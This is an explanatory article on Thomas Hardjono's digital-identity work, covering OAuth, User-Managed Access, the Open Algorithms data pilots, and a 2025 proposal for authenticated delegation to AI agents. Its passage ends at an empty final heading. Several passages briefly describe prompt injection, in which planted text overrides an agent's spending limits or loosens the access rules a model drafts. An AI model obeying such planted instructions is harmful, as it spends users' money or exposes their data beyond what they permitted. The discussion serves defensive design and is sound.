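# Thomas Hardjono on authenticated delegation and identity for AI agents

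## Thomas Hardjono's career and the identity protocols he worked on

Thomas Hardjono is a computer-security specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works mostly on digital identity, which covers how a computer system establishes who is making a request and what that party may do. He co-wrote "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents", a January 2025 proposal, with first author Tobin South and six others. The proposal describes signed credentials that let a website check which person an AI agent acts for and what that person has permitted. An AI agent here is software built on a language model that carries out tasks, such as booking a flight, with little supervision.

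The proposal builds on web standards, a field Hardjono worked in long before language models could make bookings. When an agent contacts an airline for its user, a party other than the account holder is requesting access, and the airline must check that the permission is real even though the account holder may not be present. User-Managed Access (UMA), a standard whose first version Hardjono edited, already addresses this problem for people and companies that use ordinary applications.

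### Career

Hardjono worked at NTT/ATR in Japan and at Bay Networks, a maker of network equipment, and spent five years at VeriSign, then a leading seller of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. According to the Kerberos Consortium's *Thomas Hardjono, Technical Lead & Executive Director*, an undated staff profile, he later worked at SignaCert, a start-up, and at Wave Systems. Both companies worked on trusted computing, which keeps cryptographic keys in a dedicated chip, out of reach of the machine's other software. He also co-chaired the infrastructure group of the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body responsible for the chip's specifications, and edited several of them.

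He then ran the MIT Kerberos Consortium, for over five years according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Kerberos is a login protocol. A user proves their identity once to a central server, which issues encrypted tickets that other services accept in place of a password. Engineers at MIT had designed it in the 1980s, and Hardjono's job was to promote its use on phones, connected devices and corporate cloud services.

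He moved from the consortium to MIT Connection Science, a research initiative under Alex Pentland. He was its chief technology officer by October 2020, according to Trusted Computing Group's *Thomas Hardjono* (2020), and an undated MIT Connection Science team page also lists him in that post. His later interests include digital assets. ADIA Lab's *Dr Thomas Hardjono* mentions work on connecting separate asset networks, and he co-authored the draft Secure Asset Transfer Protocol, which moves an asset between two networks without leaving a live copy on both.

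### Authentication, authorization and OAuth

Authentication means confirming who or what an entity is, and authorization means deciding what an authenticated entity may do. A bank authenticates a customer when it checks her passcode, and it may then authorize her to view a company account but not pay from it. Auditability means that the parties can inspect claims and credentials and verify that they are unaltered. This usually depends on the issuer's cryptographic signature, which fails verification if the signed record is later changed.

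AI agents complicate the first of these. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, found that the standards community has mostly treated an agent as a "workload", a running program with its own certificate, rather than as a user. The certificate identifies the program making a request, but a website also needs to know whom the program is acting for, which requires some record that a person granted it authority.

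OAuth 2.0, the most widely used way to make such a grant, is a web standard that lets a user give one application access to resources held by another service. Suppose a traveler wants her calendar service to show her flights. The calendar sends her browser to the airline's site, where she logs in and chooses whether to let the calendar read her itineraries. If she agrees, the airline sends the browser back to the calendar with a short-lived code. The calendar sends the airline this code and its own credentials, and receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every request for her itinerary. The token has a scope, here reading itineraries, so the calendar cannot use it to cancel her seat.

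The airline may also issue a refresh token that the calendar can use later to get new access tokens. If the airline changes her departure time while she is offline, the calendar still picks up the change. The calendar never receives her airline password, and she can withdraw its permission without changing that password.

In OAuth, the traveler is the resource owner and the calendar is the client. The airline system that holds the bookings is the resource server, and the one that takes her consent and issues tokens is the authorization server. UMA keeps all four names.

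An access token grants access but does not give the calendar reliable information about who the traveler is. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth 2.0, adds that information in a second token, called the ID token. The service that authenticates the user, called the OpenID Provider, issues and signs it. The ID token includes its issuer, the user it describes, the application that should accept it and its expiry time. The application that acts on the identity claim is called the relying party. Buttons that let people sign in to a site with a Google account use OpenID Connect.

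Agents already depend on these standards. *AI Identity* lists tool use as one of the most common kinds of agent interaction. It pairs OAuth 2.1, a tidied-up version of OAuth 2.0, with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

In the calendar example, the traveler approved an application that she uses herself, and she had to be at the screen to do it. The ordinary OAuth flow gives her no way to authorize a colleague in advance to see the same itinerary in a different application.

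### How User-Managed Access works

UMA is an extension of OAuth 2.0 that lets a person set, in one place, who may access resources held on many services. Hardjono edited version 1.0, *User-Managed Access (UMA) Profile of OAuth 2.0* (Hardjono, Maler and colleagues, 2015). Eve Maler, then at the software company ForgeRock, edited version 2.0, and Hardjono is the last of its four listed authors, so the design is not his alone.

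Version 2.0 has two parts. *User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0 Grant for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Maler, Machulak and colleagues, 2019) covers the exchange between an application and the authorization server. *Federated Authorization for User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0* (2019), by the same four authors, covers the link between the authorization server and the services that hold the data.

Both documents use the example of a bank customer named Alice. She has accounts at the bank and files on a cloud storage service run by someone else. She wants to share some of this with her spouse Bob, an accountant named Charline, a company that aggregates financial information, and a neighbor. They all use different applications.

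Alice first authorizes the bank's account service and the storage service to use a single authorization server, a sharing-management service that the bank hosts. Each service then registers her resources there. A registration lists the scopes available for the resource, such as viewing account data or making payments, and the authorization server returns an identifier for it. The resource is protected from registration until the service removes the entry, and Alice can set or change her policy at any time in between. She might allow Charline to view account data and allow Bob to make payments as well.

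When Charline's accounting application first asks for the data, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The application requests Alice's account data from the bank without a token.
2. The bank works out whose data this is and which scopes the request calls for, and obtains a permission ticket from the authorization server. The ticket is only a reference to the request and opens nothing. The bank refuses the application, and its refusal carries the ticket and the address of the authorization server.
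3. The application takes the ticket to the authorization server and supplies claims about Charline, whom UMA calls the requesting party. It can send them directly, for instance as an OpenID Connect ID token, or it can redirect Charline's browser to the server so that she can log in or fill out a form.
4. The authorization server checks the claims against Alice's policy. If it needs more information, it returns a fresh ticket with a hint about what is missing, and the application can try again.
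5. If the policy allows access, the server issues a requesting party token. This is an OAuth access token specific to one combination of requesting party, application, authorization server, resource server and owner.
6. The application repeats its original request with the token, and the bank releases the data.

The check in step 4 has a precise form. For each resource *r* that the ticket covers, the authorization server computes the set of scopes it must decide on:

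RequestedScopes(*r*) = TicketScopes(*r*) ∪ (RegisteredScopes ∩ RequestedScopes)

TicketScopes(*r*) is the set of scopes that the resource server put in the ticket for resource *r*. RegisteredScopes is the set that the application registered with the authorization server beforehand, and RequestedScopes, without the *r*, is the set it has just requested. Because of the intersection, an application cannot obtain extra scopes simply by naming them in a request. The authorization server then tests each scope in the combined set against the owner's policy and keeps the ones that pass.

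Maler and colleagues give the example of a photo album. An application tries to edit the album, so the ticket covers "edit" for the album and "view" for each of two photos inside it. The application also asks for "download", which it has registered for. The server has to decide on six scopes: edit and download for the album, and view and download for each photo. The owner's policy allows this requesting party only one of the six, which is to view the first photo.

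The server may issue a token for that single photo, or it may refuse the request entirely because partial access could be useless. It can also hold the request and notify the owner, who may then add a policy that covers it. This last option matters for delegation generally because it involves the owner only in requests that the policy did not foresee.

### What UMA adds, and what it leaves open

UMA lets an owner grant access to another party, whereas OAuth alone authorizes an application. The owner can also decide before a request is made. For example, a policy that Alice wrote last month can be applied to a request today.

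The 2015 text already allowed for automated clients. In one of its examples, a survey company uses "an autonomous web service" to compile population statistics from people's personal data stores. The company is the requesting party and the service is its client. Both versions define the requesting party as a natural or legal person. An AI agent is neither, so it would also have to be a client, the software through which someone else seeks access. But version 2.0 lets the authorization server gather claims about the client as well as the requesting party. The 2025 proposal returns to UMA for users who run several agents.

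The standard specifies the messages between servers but not the language in which Alice writes her policy, so two conforming products can offer her very different controls. The bank can still refuse a request on its own criteria, even when the token is sufficient. Contracts and law, rather than the standard, determine who is responsible if a policy is wrong, and Maler and colleagues recommend that the parties settle this by agreement.

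Putting all the policies in one place gives Alice a single point of control, but she has to trust whoever runs the authorization server. The server handles requests for resources across many services, so its operator could learn a great deal about who deals with whom, and an error or break-in there could affect every service that relies on it.

In a 2019 IEEE article on federated authorization, Hardjono extended UMA to decentralized identity, in which people hold identifiers and credentials that no single provider controls. Their data still stays with banks, hospitals and employers, each of which needs instructions about who may access it. UMA suits this setting fairly well because an authorization server can accept claims from outside issuers, and can list the issuers it will accept when it requests more information from an application. The server can handle a requesting party it has not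 known before, but it needs a reason to trust the issuer, which a message format cannot provide.

### Publication and adoption

The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital-identity standards, published UMA 1.0 in 2015. Hardjono and his co-authors also submitted the text to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes most internet protocols, including OAuth 2.0. Anyone may submit a draft, which lapses after six months unless its authors renew it or the IETF takes it further. *User-Managed Access (UMA) Profile of OAuth 2.0* (Hardjono, Maler and colleagues, 2016) was last revised in January 2016. It expired as an individual submission, so UMA 1.0 never became an IETF standard.

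Under version 1.0, an application needed a separate OAuth token, representing the requesting party's approval, before it could request access from the authorization server. Version 2.0 simplified the design by dropping this step and making the exchange an additional OAuth grant, which is a way of obtaining an access token. It also moved resource registration into the second document and made that part optional, although the Kantara Initiative advises implementers to use both documents for the full benefit. The specifications have been stable since 2018. The two drafts that their authors filed with the IETF in February 2019 had informational status, a category below the standards track, and were set to expire that August.

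Adoption of UMA has been a concern from the start. Kantara set up a developer group to encourage it within months of version 1.0, as eWeek's *Kantara Initiative Aims to Push User-Managed Access Forward* (2015) reported, and the UMA work group has more recently worked on use cases for particular sectors for the same reason. In Canada, the vendor Identos adopted UMA 2.0 for Ontario's trusted accounts, which residents use to manage health information and check in for medical appointments, according to Biometric Update's *Health info and digital ID app in Canada integrates user managed access*. Researchers have also built on UMA in SolidLab's *Authorization for Data Spaces (A4DS)*, a draft profile for organizations that share data with one another.

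The most substantial case is the British pensions dashboard, a government-backed service that will show people all their pensions in one place. Kantara Initiative's *Pension Dashboard Use-Case Report* describes how UMA applies to it. The problem is close to Alice's, since one person's pensions may be held by several providers that have no dealings with each other. A central consent and authorization service acts as the authorization server, and the pension providers are the resource servers.

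Legal requirements got pension providers to connect to the dashboards after persuasion had failed. The FCA, the financial regulator, required the providers it regulates to connect by October 31, 2026. Two weeks before the deadline, the head of MaPS, the public body in charge, expected 96% of the records covered by legislation to be connected in time (Stapleton, 2026, *MaPS CEO says vast majority of records will be connected to dashboards*). By November, more than 2,400 schemes and providers had joined (Professional Pensions, 2026, *Minister says Pensions Dashboard expected to launch in summer 2027*).

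That is good evidence that many independent institutions can connect to a shared authorization system. The service has not opened to the public, so it doesn't yet show how ordinary people manage with one. The pensions minister, Torsten Bell, expects it to open in summer 2027 (Shaw, 2026, *Pensions dashboard expected to launch in summer 2027, says minister*).

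## Open Algorithms: sending approved algorithms to the data

UMA lets a person decide who may see her data, but anyone she approves receives the data and can keep a copy. While UMA was moving from version 1.0 to 2.0, Hardjono worked with Alex Pentland on Open Algorithms (OPAL), a method that avoids giving out copies. Someone with a question chooses an approved algorithm, and the organization that holds the data runs it and returns only the answer.

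In *Open Algorithms for Identity Federation*, Hardjono and Pentland (2017) applied this method to digital identity. They claimed that "the identity problem today is a data-sharing problem".

### Why a name and address are of little use

A shop that lets customers sign in through an OpenID Provider usually learns a name, an email address and perhaps a phone number. These fixed attributes, as Hardjono and Pentland called them, are enough to open an account but don't help the shop judge whether a new customer will pay. The large social media companies know far more about their users. Other businesses typically buy incomplete profiles from data aggregators, which compile them through methods such as web scraping.

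Banks and phone companies hold better data, but privacy law and business risk stop them from sharing it in raw form. Every copy also gives thieves another target. Hardjono and Pentland cited the thefts of customer records from Anthem, a health insurer, and Equifax, a credit bureau. In their view, services know too little about people because they have no safe way to use other organizations' data.

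That describes a lender's problem well. It is less convincing for a website that only needs to authenticate a user, because knowing more about the account holder's finances does not show that she is the person logging in.

### The principles

OPAL came out of Pentland's research group at the MIT Media Lab, which had found that small amounts of data, once combined, can compromise a person's privacy. *Mobile data for humanitarian action* (Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that four data points are enough to pick out one person 95% of the time in a phone dataset of 1.5 million people. Deleting names therefore gives little protection. An earlier MIT project, openPDS, had tried a personal data store that gave out "safe answers" about its owner instead of the underlying records.

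Hardjono and three colleagues wrote *Towards an Internet of Trusted Data* (Pentland, Shrier and colleagues, 2016) to advise a cybersecurity commission that President Obama had set up. The paper drew on a workshop at MIT with executives from companies such as IBM and AT&T. It presented OPAL as a "transition technology", simple enough to deploy while researchers worked on Enigma, an MIT system for computing on encrypted data. Under the plan, a database would first answer a few fixed questions with totals, then run vetted scripts, and only later use encryption. The submission also appeared in *Trust::Data* (2016), a book that Hardjono edited with Pentland and David Shrier. MIT Press published an expanded edition, *Trusted Data*, in 2019.

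By 2017 Hardjono and Pentland had settled on these principles:

- Algorithms go to the data, so nobody has to gather the data in one place.
- Raw data never leaves its repository and stays under its owner's control.
- The data provider publishes only algorithms that have passed a check for privacy violations, bias and other unintended effects.
- The repository returns only safe answers. These contain no personally identifying information unless the person has agreed, which may mean returning only totals and averages.
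- People give explicit consent before an algorithm uses their data, and they can withdraw it.
- Organizations that share data in this way vet algorithms together and accept a common set of legal rules.

### How a query works

Suppose a health department wants to know how many people traveled between two districts last week, and a phone company has the data. MIT's software handles the exchange as follows.

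1. The department picks an algorithm from a published list. Each one comes in a template with a description, an identifier, the repository it is meant for, the format of the data and sometimes a price. The data provider or the algorithm's author signs the template, so the department can check where it came from.
2. The department uses the template to build an "OPAL contract", a structured message that includes the algorithm's identifier. It signs the contract and sends it to the phone company's repository, with payment if required.
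3. The repository verifies the signature, checks who the department is and runs the algorithm on its own data.
4. The repository puts the result in a response, signs it and returns it. The two sides can encrypt the sensitive parts of both messages.

The department sends only the identifier of an already vetted algorithm, which keeps untested code away from the data. The signatures on the messages do not establish that the answer is correct or harmless.

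When several organizations share data, a gateway can pass the query to the right members and collect their answers. Any member may decline to respond.

### Answers about one person

Hardjono and Pentland proposed adding such queries to an ordinary login. A lender sends a loan applicant's browser to an OpenID Provider and attaches a request to run, for example, an algorithm that estimates creditworthiness. The OpenID Provider authenticates the applicant and forwards the request to banks or phone companies that hold data about her. They run the algorithm, and the OpenID Provider passes their signed answers to the lender. Hardjono and Pentland suggested pricing an estimate that combines location and card data differently from one that uses card data alone. They also wanted the applicant to receive a payment, even if only pennies.

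A total over thousands of phone users can hide each of them, but a credit estimate is meant to reveal something about one named person. Her safety therefore depends on her consent and on the rules for what the lender may do with the estimate, which could be more sensitive than her address.

A consent notice would therefore identify the algorithm, the dataset, the data provider and the querier, and give the terms of use in plain language. Hardjono and Pentland proposed using UMA to manage consent. The lender gets a consent token from the applicant's authorization server and signs the token together with its request, which ties her consent to that query. UMA also treats the company that runs an application as a separate legal party. They warned that under OAuth alone, such a company could read the questions and answers passing through its software without owing any duty to the people involved.

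This is more specific than a request to "share your data", but the applicant has more to understand. Hardjono and Pentland wanted people to be able to understand the algorithms they consent to, and few borrowers could assess a statistical model of card payments.

The members' legal agreement, called a trust framework, would build on commercial law and any statute on identity systems, such as the one Virginia passed in 2015. It would set out who bears the risk if, say, a bank matched the applicant to someone else's records. It would also limit how much private information an answer may release. Hardjono and Pentland left drafting these rules to future work, so their design has no general limit on disclosure.

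### How two safe answers expose one person

Totals can still reveal an individual's data. Suppose a bank releases totals only for groups of at least 15 customers, a threshold similar to one that Colquhoun and colleagues give as an example. An analyst asks for the combined monthly income of all 50 customers in a village, and the bank returns $212,400. The analyst then asks for the combined income of the 49 customers under 80, and the bank returns $206,900. The difference, $5,500, is the monthly income of the one customer aged 80 or over.

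$212,400 − $206,900 = $5,500

This is the monthly income of the only customer aged 80 or over, and anyone in the village could name her. Both queries met the bank's rule, and neither total alone reveals her income.

Pentland and colleagues recognized in 2016 that someone could identify people by correlating several responses. Hardjono and Pentland partly addressed this by allowing a repository to refuse to answer when it detects several related queries. In this example, the bank might notice that the two groups differ by one customer.

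They did not explain how a repository would detect this. The analyst could have a colleague send the other query, or could repeat the original one after a customer leaves the bank. If two organizations hold data on the same people, each might see only one of the requests. A bank that refused every overlapping query would also refuse most useful ones, since statistics about the same village nearly always overlap. Logs can help trace the analyst, but only after the income has been revealed.

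Vetting doesn't solve the problem, because one harmless algorithm for adding up incomes could produce both totals. Encrypted computation, the eventual goal of the 2016 plan, doesn't solve it either, because it hides the records from the computers that process them but the analyst still receives both totals.

A technique called differential privacy does address it. As Bird, Allen and Walker (2020) explain, an algorithm is differentially private if it adds enough random noise to mask any one person's contribution. In the standard definition, *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ by one person, *M* is the randomized algorithm and *S* is any set of possible answers:

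Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If the bank caps each income at $10,000 and sets ε to 1, a common method adds noise averaging $10,000 in size to each total. The analyst can still subtract one total from the other, but the result is now off by $15,000 on average, which is too much to reveal an income of $5,500. The village total is off by about 5%. The same noise would be negligible in a total for 50,000 customers with similar incomes.

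The bank also has to limit the number of queries, because an analyst can cancel out the noise by averaging many answers. Hardjono and Pentland's principles do not require differential privacy, although an OPAL repository could use it.

### Who decides that an algorithm is fair

Hardjono and Pentland made each data provider responsible for the algorithms it publishes, and a group's members jointly responsible for those they share. They required algorithms to be free from bias but gave no test for bias. They deliberately left "algorithm" undefined so that each group could choose its own format and rules.

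That flexibility is useful, but it leaves each group to invent its own vetting procedure. Checking a count of phone users is very different from checking a credit model. A credit model might be equally accurate in two neighborhoods and still reject far more applicants in one, and whether that counts as bias depends on the measure the group adopts. A data provider that earns a fee for each query also has a financial reason to approve the model.

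### The pilots in Senegal and Colombia

The wider OPAL project tested the method on mobile phone data. Its founders were Data-Pop Alliance (a nonprofit that works on data and development), Imperial College London, the MIT Media Lab, the phone company Orange and the World Economic Forum. Hardjono's documented contribution is writing on principles and identity. The project's May 2018 status report (OPAL, 2018) lists Pentland on the executive committee but does not list Hardjono there or among the staff.

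The pilots started in 2017 with €1.5 million from the French development agency. Two phone companies, Sonatel in Senegal and Telefónica in Colombia, took part along with the national statistics offices. The pilots used call detail records, which phone companies generate whenever a customer uses the network.

The initial version in Senegal was a stopgap that let users view population densities, call volumes and migration figures the project had already calculated from 2013 records. The next version was to run algorithms on the phone companies' own servers. By the end of 2018, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *OPAL Case Study*, both countries had demonstration versions with three algorithms. The platform in Senegal worked from end to end on real data and was undergoing security tests. In *OPAL* (2019), Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues described the platform,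 including its layers of privacy protection and an algorithm for estimating population density.

One test user, IPAR, a research organization in Senegal, wanted to map weekly markets and people's journeys to them. Another, Fundación Ideas para la Paz (FIP), a Colombian foundation, wanted to study displacement, the movement of drug dealing after an intervention in Bogotá's Bronx district, and extortion calls from prisons. The pilots showed that the software could run and that phone companies would sign the contracts. The case study contains no results from these projects and no government decision based on them.

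Each country also had an ethics council of 10 to 12 organizations, which met quarterly and advised on bias, legality and sensitive uses. FIP sat on the Colombian council while proposing uses of its own, so that council was not fully independent of the users. The councils' work mattered because an answer that identifies no one can still harm a group. For example, a map of where drug dealing may move next could bring more police to a neighborhood.

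Data protection authorities approved the pilots. Hardjono and Pentland's principles call for individual consent, but the case study does not describe any step at which phone subscribers gave it.

### Whether OPAL is still in use

The project aimed to reach up to ten countries by 2025. In September 2019 the Hewlett Foundation granted it $250,000 to move beyond testing and get its figures used in government decisions, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *King Baudouin Foundation* (2019). A few months later the founders asked Flowminder, a nonprofit that analyzes phone data, to lead the work with mobile operators. Flowminder used its own software, FlowKit, and began in Haiti. It planned to offer some older data for free and charge for recent estimates.

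Data-Pop Alliance kept the OPAL name for other projects in Senegal, though there is no sign that the 2017 platform came into routine use. One of these projects, OPAL for Humanitarian Action, planned to combine Sonatel's call records with satellite and survey data to help with flood response. It ran from June 2023 to February 2025, according to Data-Pop Alliance's *Senegal*. Its successor, OPAL for Floods, is a 16-month pilot that began in September 2025. Data-Pop Alliance says the system forecasts floods from satellite and historical data and triggers cash transfers, but does not mention call records.

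The method is still current. Colquhoun and colleagues, one of whom works at Data-Pop Alliance, list five ways of sharing phone data, including "query-only access", which they describe as sending algorithms to the data. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, led a project from 2023 to 2025 on standard methods for processing phone operators' data this way. Such systems are still hard to sustain because donors tend to pay for short pilots. Partners can also take 12 to 18 months to agree on who may do what with the data, which is sometimes longer than they take to build the technology.

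## How authenticated delegation to an AI agent works

Under Hardjono and Pentland's login design, a lender had to attach a person's consent to each question about her. AI agents need something similar, because they can spend money and change records as well as ask questions, and a website usually has no evidence that anyone approved. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way to supply it. They define authenticated delegation as giving an AI agent a task in such a way that third parties can verify:

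- that they are dealing with an AI agent
- which person it acts for
- that this person has permitted the specific action.

### Why existing methods fall short

A traveler who wants an agent to buy a plane ticket could put her card number in the prompt and tell the agent to spend no more than $600. The airline cannot enforce that limit because it never sees the prompt. The limit holds only as long as the model follows it, and an attacker may be able to override it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the model reads.

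She could give the agent her airline password instead. The airline would then see an ordinary login and let the agent do everything her account allows. South and colleagues illustrate the risk with a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it access to all the records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard warning that the agent did not use all the information. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a human review the video.

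A user-agent string is a short label that a browser or bot sends with each request to identify its software. Some websites use it to block bots, such as those labeled "GPTBot". An AI company could add the user's name and permissions to the string, but the string is unsigned, and any other program could send the same text.

### The three tokens

South and colleagues' proposal relies on three digital records. One of them, the user ID token, is the standard OpenID Connect ID token.

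The agent-ID token describes the agent. It may contain little more than a unique identifier, or it may also include the agent's capabilities and limitations, its documentation and its relationships to other AI systems.

The delegation token links the user to the agent and specifies the authority granted and its limits. It contains an expiry time or an address where a website can check whether the user has revoked the token. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal, which helps a site direct the agent to the right page, and an address for logging the agent's actions.

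The delegation token refers to the other two by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. If *U* is the user ID token, *A* the agent-ID token and *H* the hash function, the delegation token *D* looks roughly like this:

*D* = Sign(*H*(*U*), *H*(*A*), limits, expiry time)

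A website that receives all three tokens computes *H*(*U*) and *H*(*A*) itself and compares them with the values in *D*. The hashes won't match if someone pairs the delegation token with another agent's agent-ID token, and the signature check will fail if someone changes a $600 limit to $6,000.

These checks do not stop a thief who copies all three tokens and uses them with a different agent. South and colleagues discuss this threat, called instance spoofing, and cite earlier work by their co-author Alan Chan and others, who recommend signing an agent's output together with its ID. However, even a harmless edit to the output then breaks the signature.

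### From login to purchase

For the traveler's ticket, the process would run as follows.

1. The traveler logs in to her OpenID Provider, which issues her user ID token.
2. She registers the agent with the provider as her delegate. The company that supplies the agent can do this in the background when she creates it.
3. She issues a delegation token with the limits for this task.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the airline. South and colleagues suggest packing the tokens into a verifiable credential, a signed set of claims that its holder can present to anyone for checking. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the format.
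5. The airline checks the tokens, with the provider's help, and compares the request with the limits.

Sometimes both parties are agents, and they may use different providers. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that submits a patient's claim to an insurer's agent. If neither can check the other, an impostor could submit false claims, or the insurer's agent could reject valid ones.

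The hospital's agent first presents its credential. The insurer's agent asks the hospital's provider to confirm it, but that provider answers only parties it can authenticate. The insurer's agent therefore shows its own agent-ID token, which the hospital's provider checks with the insurer's provider. The insurer's agent then presents its credential, and the hospital's agent checks it in the same way. This process works only if the two providers have already agreed to accept each other's statements.

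### A $600 ticket

Suppose the traveler wants to fly from Boston to Denver on May 12. She tells the agent this and issues a delegation token that lets it buy tickets on one airline's site, at up to $600 per purchase, for the next 24 hours. The airline would treat three possible purchases like this:

| Ticket | Approved site? | $600 or less? | Within 24 hours? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $540, flying May 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
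| $720, flying May 12 | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| $540, flying May 21 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

The May 21 ticket is useless to her, yet every check worked correctly. Her token limited where the agent could shop and how much it could spend, but it didn't specify the travel date.

South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping from task scoping. Resource scoping limits the data, tools or services an agent can use or modify, while task scoping limits the actions or workflows it may carry out. The airline's site and the traveler's stored card are resources, and the airline can enforce limits on their use with simple comparisons. The task was flying to Denver on May 12, and only the agent had that information.

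She could add the date to the token, and an airline that supported such a field would refuse the May 21 ticket. But she would also have to anticipate every other problem, such as an overnight layover, and the airline would need a field for each condition. South and colleagues list standard scope definitions for common agent tasks as future work.

A $600 limit per purchase also doesn't cap total spending, since an agent could buy two $540 tickets and spend $1,080. To cap the total, the airline would have to keep a running total, and a delegation that covered several sites would need one across all of them. *Provable Authority* (2026), a later proposal, describes a system that does this by reserving part of an overall limit before it issues a single-use credential. It also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses a hash to tie the user's signed authorization to the contents of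 a transaction, so an authorization for the May 12 ticket should not work for the one on May 21.

### Turning wishes into rules

South and colleagues use structured resource limits as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting language. An instruction to protect "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. If a folder is read-only, however, an agent cannot change its contents, even if an attacker has tricked the model. Such limits also work with existing access-control systems and are easy to log.

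Structured rules have their own drawbacks. A policy in a formal language such as XACML can become very long and may need rewriting for each system the agent uses. These languages also handle open-ended tasks poorly, and most users would struggle to write in them.

In the proposed solution, a language model drafts the rules. In one example, a user writes that an agent may read from and write to directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. The model lists the project's directories and adds a rule that blocks "financials2023". The user then reviews the draft, corrects it if necessary and approves it. If the rules neither allow nor forbid a request, the system can stop and ask the user.

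South and colleagues concede that the model may translate the instruction wrongly and that the user may not notice, especially in a long policy. For example, if the project also had an "invoices" folder, a rule that blocked only "financials2023" would leave it open. They also note that rules go out of date as people add new folders.

Prompt injection is a more serious problem while a model is drafting the rules that set the agent's resource limits than during the task itself. An agent misled during the task is still bound by those limits, but an attacker who misleads the drafting model may be able to loosen them. Keeping the drafting separate from the agent's normal conversations reduces this risk but does not remove it.

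The user's review is the main safeguard against errors and attacks, but people who see too many approval requests start to accept them without reading. South and colleagues call the whole workflow "relatively straightforward" to implement, though they leave for future work how reliably models translate instructions into rules.

Outside parties also have to enforce many of the limits. The $600 cap does nothing if the airline ignores it.

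### Who signs the delegation token

In the main text of their paper, South and colleagues have the user sign the delegation token. In an appendix, they describe the OpenID Provider issuing it instead, using the identifier that the agent received at registration. They do not choose between these designs, which require trust in different parties.

To sign the token herself, the traveler needs a private key, a secret that only she controls, and software that protects the key and replaces it if she loses her phone. The airline needs the matching public key and a reason to believe that it belongs to her. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) already describes a similar option, in which a person runs a "self-issued" provider that signs its own ID tokens and includes the public key in them. A website can then recognize the same key on a later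 visit, but the key doesn't prove who the person is, so someone still has to vouch for that, most likely an established provider.

If the provider issues the token, the traveler only has to log in and approve the request. The airline can check the signature with the same keys it uses for the provider's other tokens. But the traveler and the airline must both trust the provider to issue delegations only when the traveler asks for them. A dishonest employee at the provider, or a thief who took over the traveler's account, could create a delegation that looked genuine.

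Provider-issued tokens would probably be much easier to introduce, but a user's own signature would be better evidence in a dispute, as long as nobody else had access to her key.

### Can the airline accept her ID token?

South and colleagues describe a merchant sending a user's ID token to the OpenID Provider to get more information about the user. They believe this could be extended to agents, but OpenID Connect does not work that way.

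Sakimura and colleagues require an application to reject any ID token that does not list that application in its audience, the token's intended recipients. If the traveler logged in through the company that supplies her agent, her ID token would name that company's application, so an airline that followed the rule would have to reject it. The provider also would not release her details in exchange for the ID token, because that request requires an access token.

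The audience rule helps prevent a dishonest website from reusing a visitor's token to log in elsewhere as her. South and colleagues count audience restriction among the security benefits of OpenID Connect. *JWT aud claim issues*, a ticket raised after a December 2012 call about the standard, had already warned that the restriction "potentially limits the use of the ID token in other contexts". A token can now list several audiences, but the provider would need to know in advance which airline the agent would use. Each recipient must also reject a token that lists an audience it does not trust.

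Another difficulty is that the delegation can outlast the ID token. The sample ID token from Sakimura and colleagues is valid for 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, while the traveler's delegation lasts 24 hours. If she logs in again, she gets a new ID token whose hash doesn't match her delegation token.

An extension to the standard could fix both problems, for instance by having the provider issue a separate, longer-lasting token addressed to the airline. South and colleagues present their proposal as an extension but do not specify these changes, so their claim of compatibility with existing systems is too strong for this part of the design.

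### Verifiable credentials as an alternative

An OpenID Provider takes part in every login, so it could track which services each agent uses and build a detailed profile of the agent's user. South and colleagues call this a potential "single point of surveillance". One remedy they suggest is for the provider to give each website a different identifier for the same user. This stops websites from matching their records, but the provider can still connect the identifiers, so it could still build the profile.

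Verifiable credentials offer more privacy. An issuer signs a credential once, and the holder can present it to many websites without involving a central provider each time. The holder can also reveal only the claims each site needs.

The drawbacks of the two approaches are harder to compare. With OpenID Connect, users may have to sign in separately to every service their agent uses, much as they do when setting up a new email program. An agent could skip this by presenting its delegation token directly, but the website would have less assurance that the token was still current. Credentials avoid the repeated sign-ins, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, such as renewing and revoking tokens, and some systems would need to consult a blockchain for each check.

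OpenID Connect is also more mature than the credential format. Its first final version dates from 2014, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has adopted the current text as a recommendation, according to ITU's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025). The credential format is also a finished standard, and W3C published version 1.1 as a recommendation in March 2022, but more software supports OpenID Connect, and it has more deployments.

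South and colleagues favor a mixture, such as an agent-ID token with a verifiable credential inside it. Websites could then adopt credentials gradually, but the provider would still see the agent's activity whenever a website checked a token with the provider. They concede that credentials alone could meet the same requirements, so their main argument for OpenID Connect is that many services already use it.

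### One policy for several agents

A person with several agents might not want to set limits for each one separately. South and colleagues suggest using UMA so that one policy covers them all. They treat the agents as resource servers, the role that Alice's bank plays in UMA's own example.

This works well when other people want something from the agents. For example, a colleague's scheduling agent might ask the traveler's calendar agent when she is free, and her UMA policy would determine the answer. It is a poor match for buying a ticket, where the agent requests access and the airline holds the resource. There, UMA would treat the agent as a client, and the airline would have to rely on the traveler's authorization server. South and colleagues discuss the idea in only one paragraph and do not work out this second arrangement.

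### From proposal to position paper

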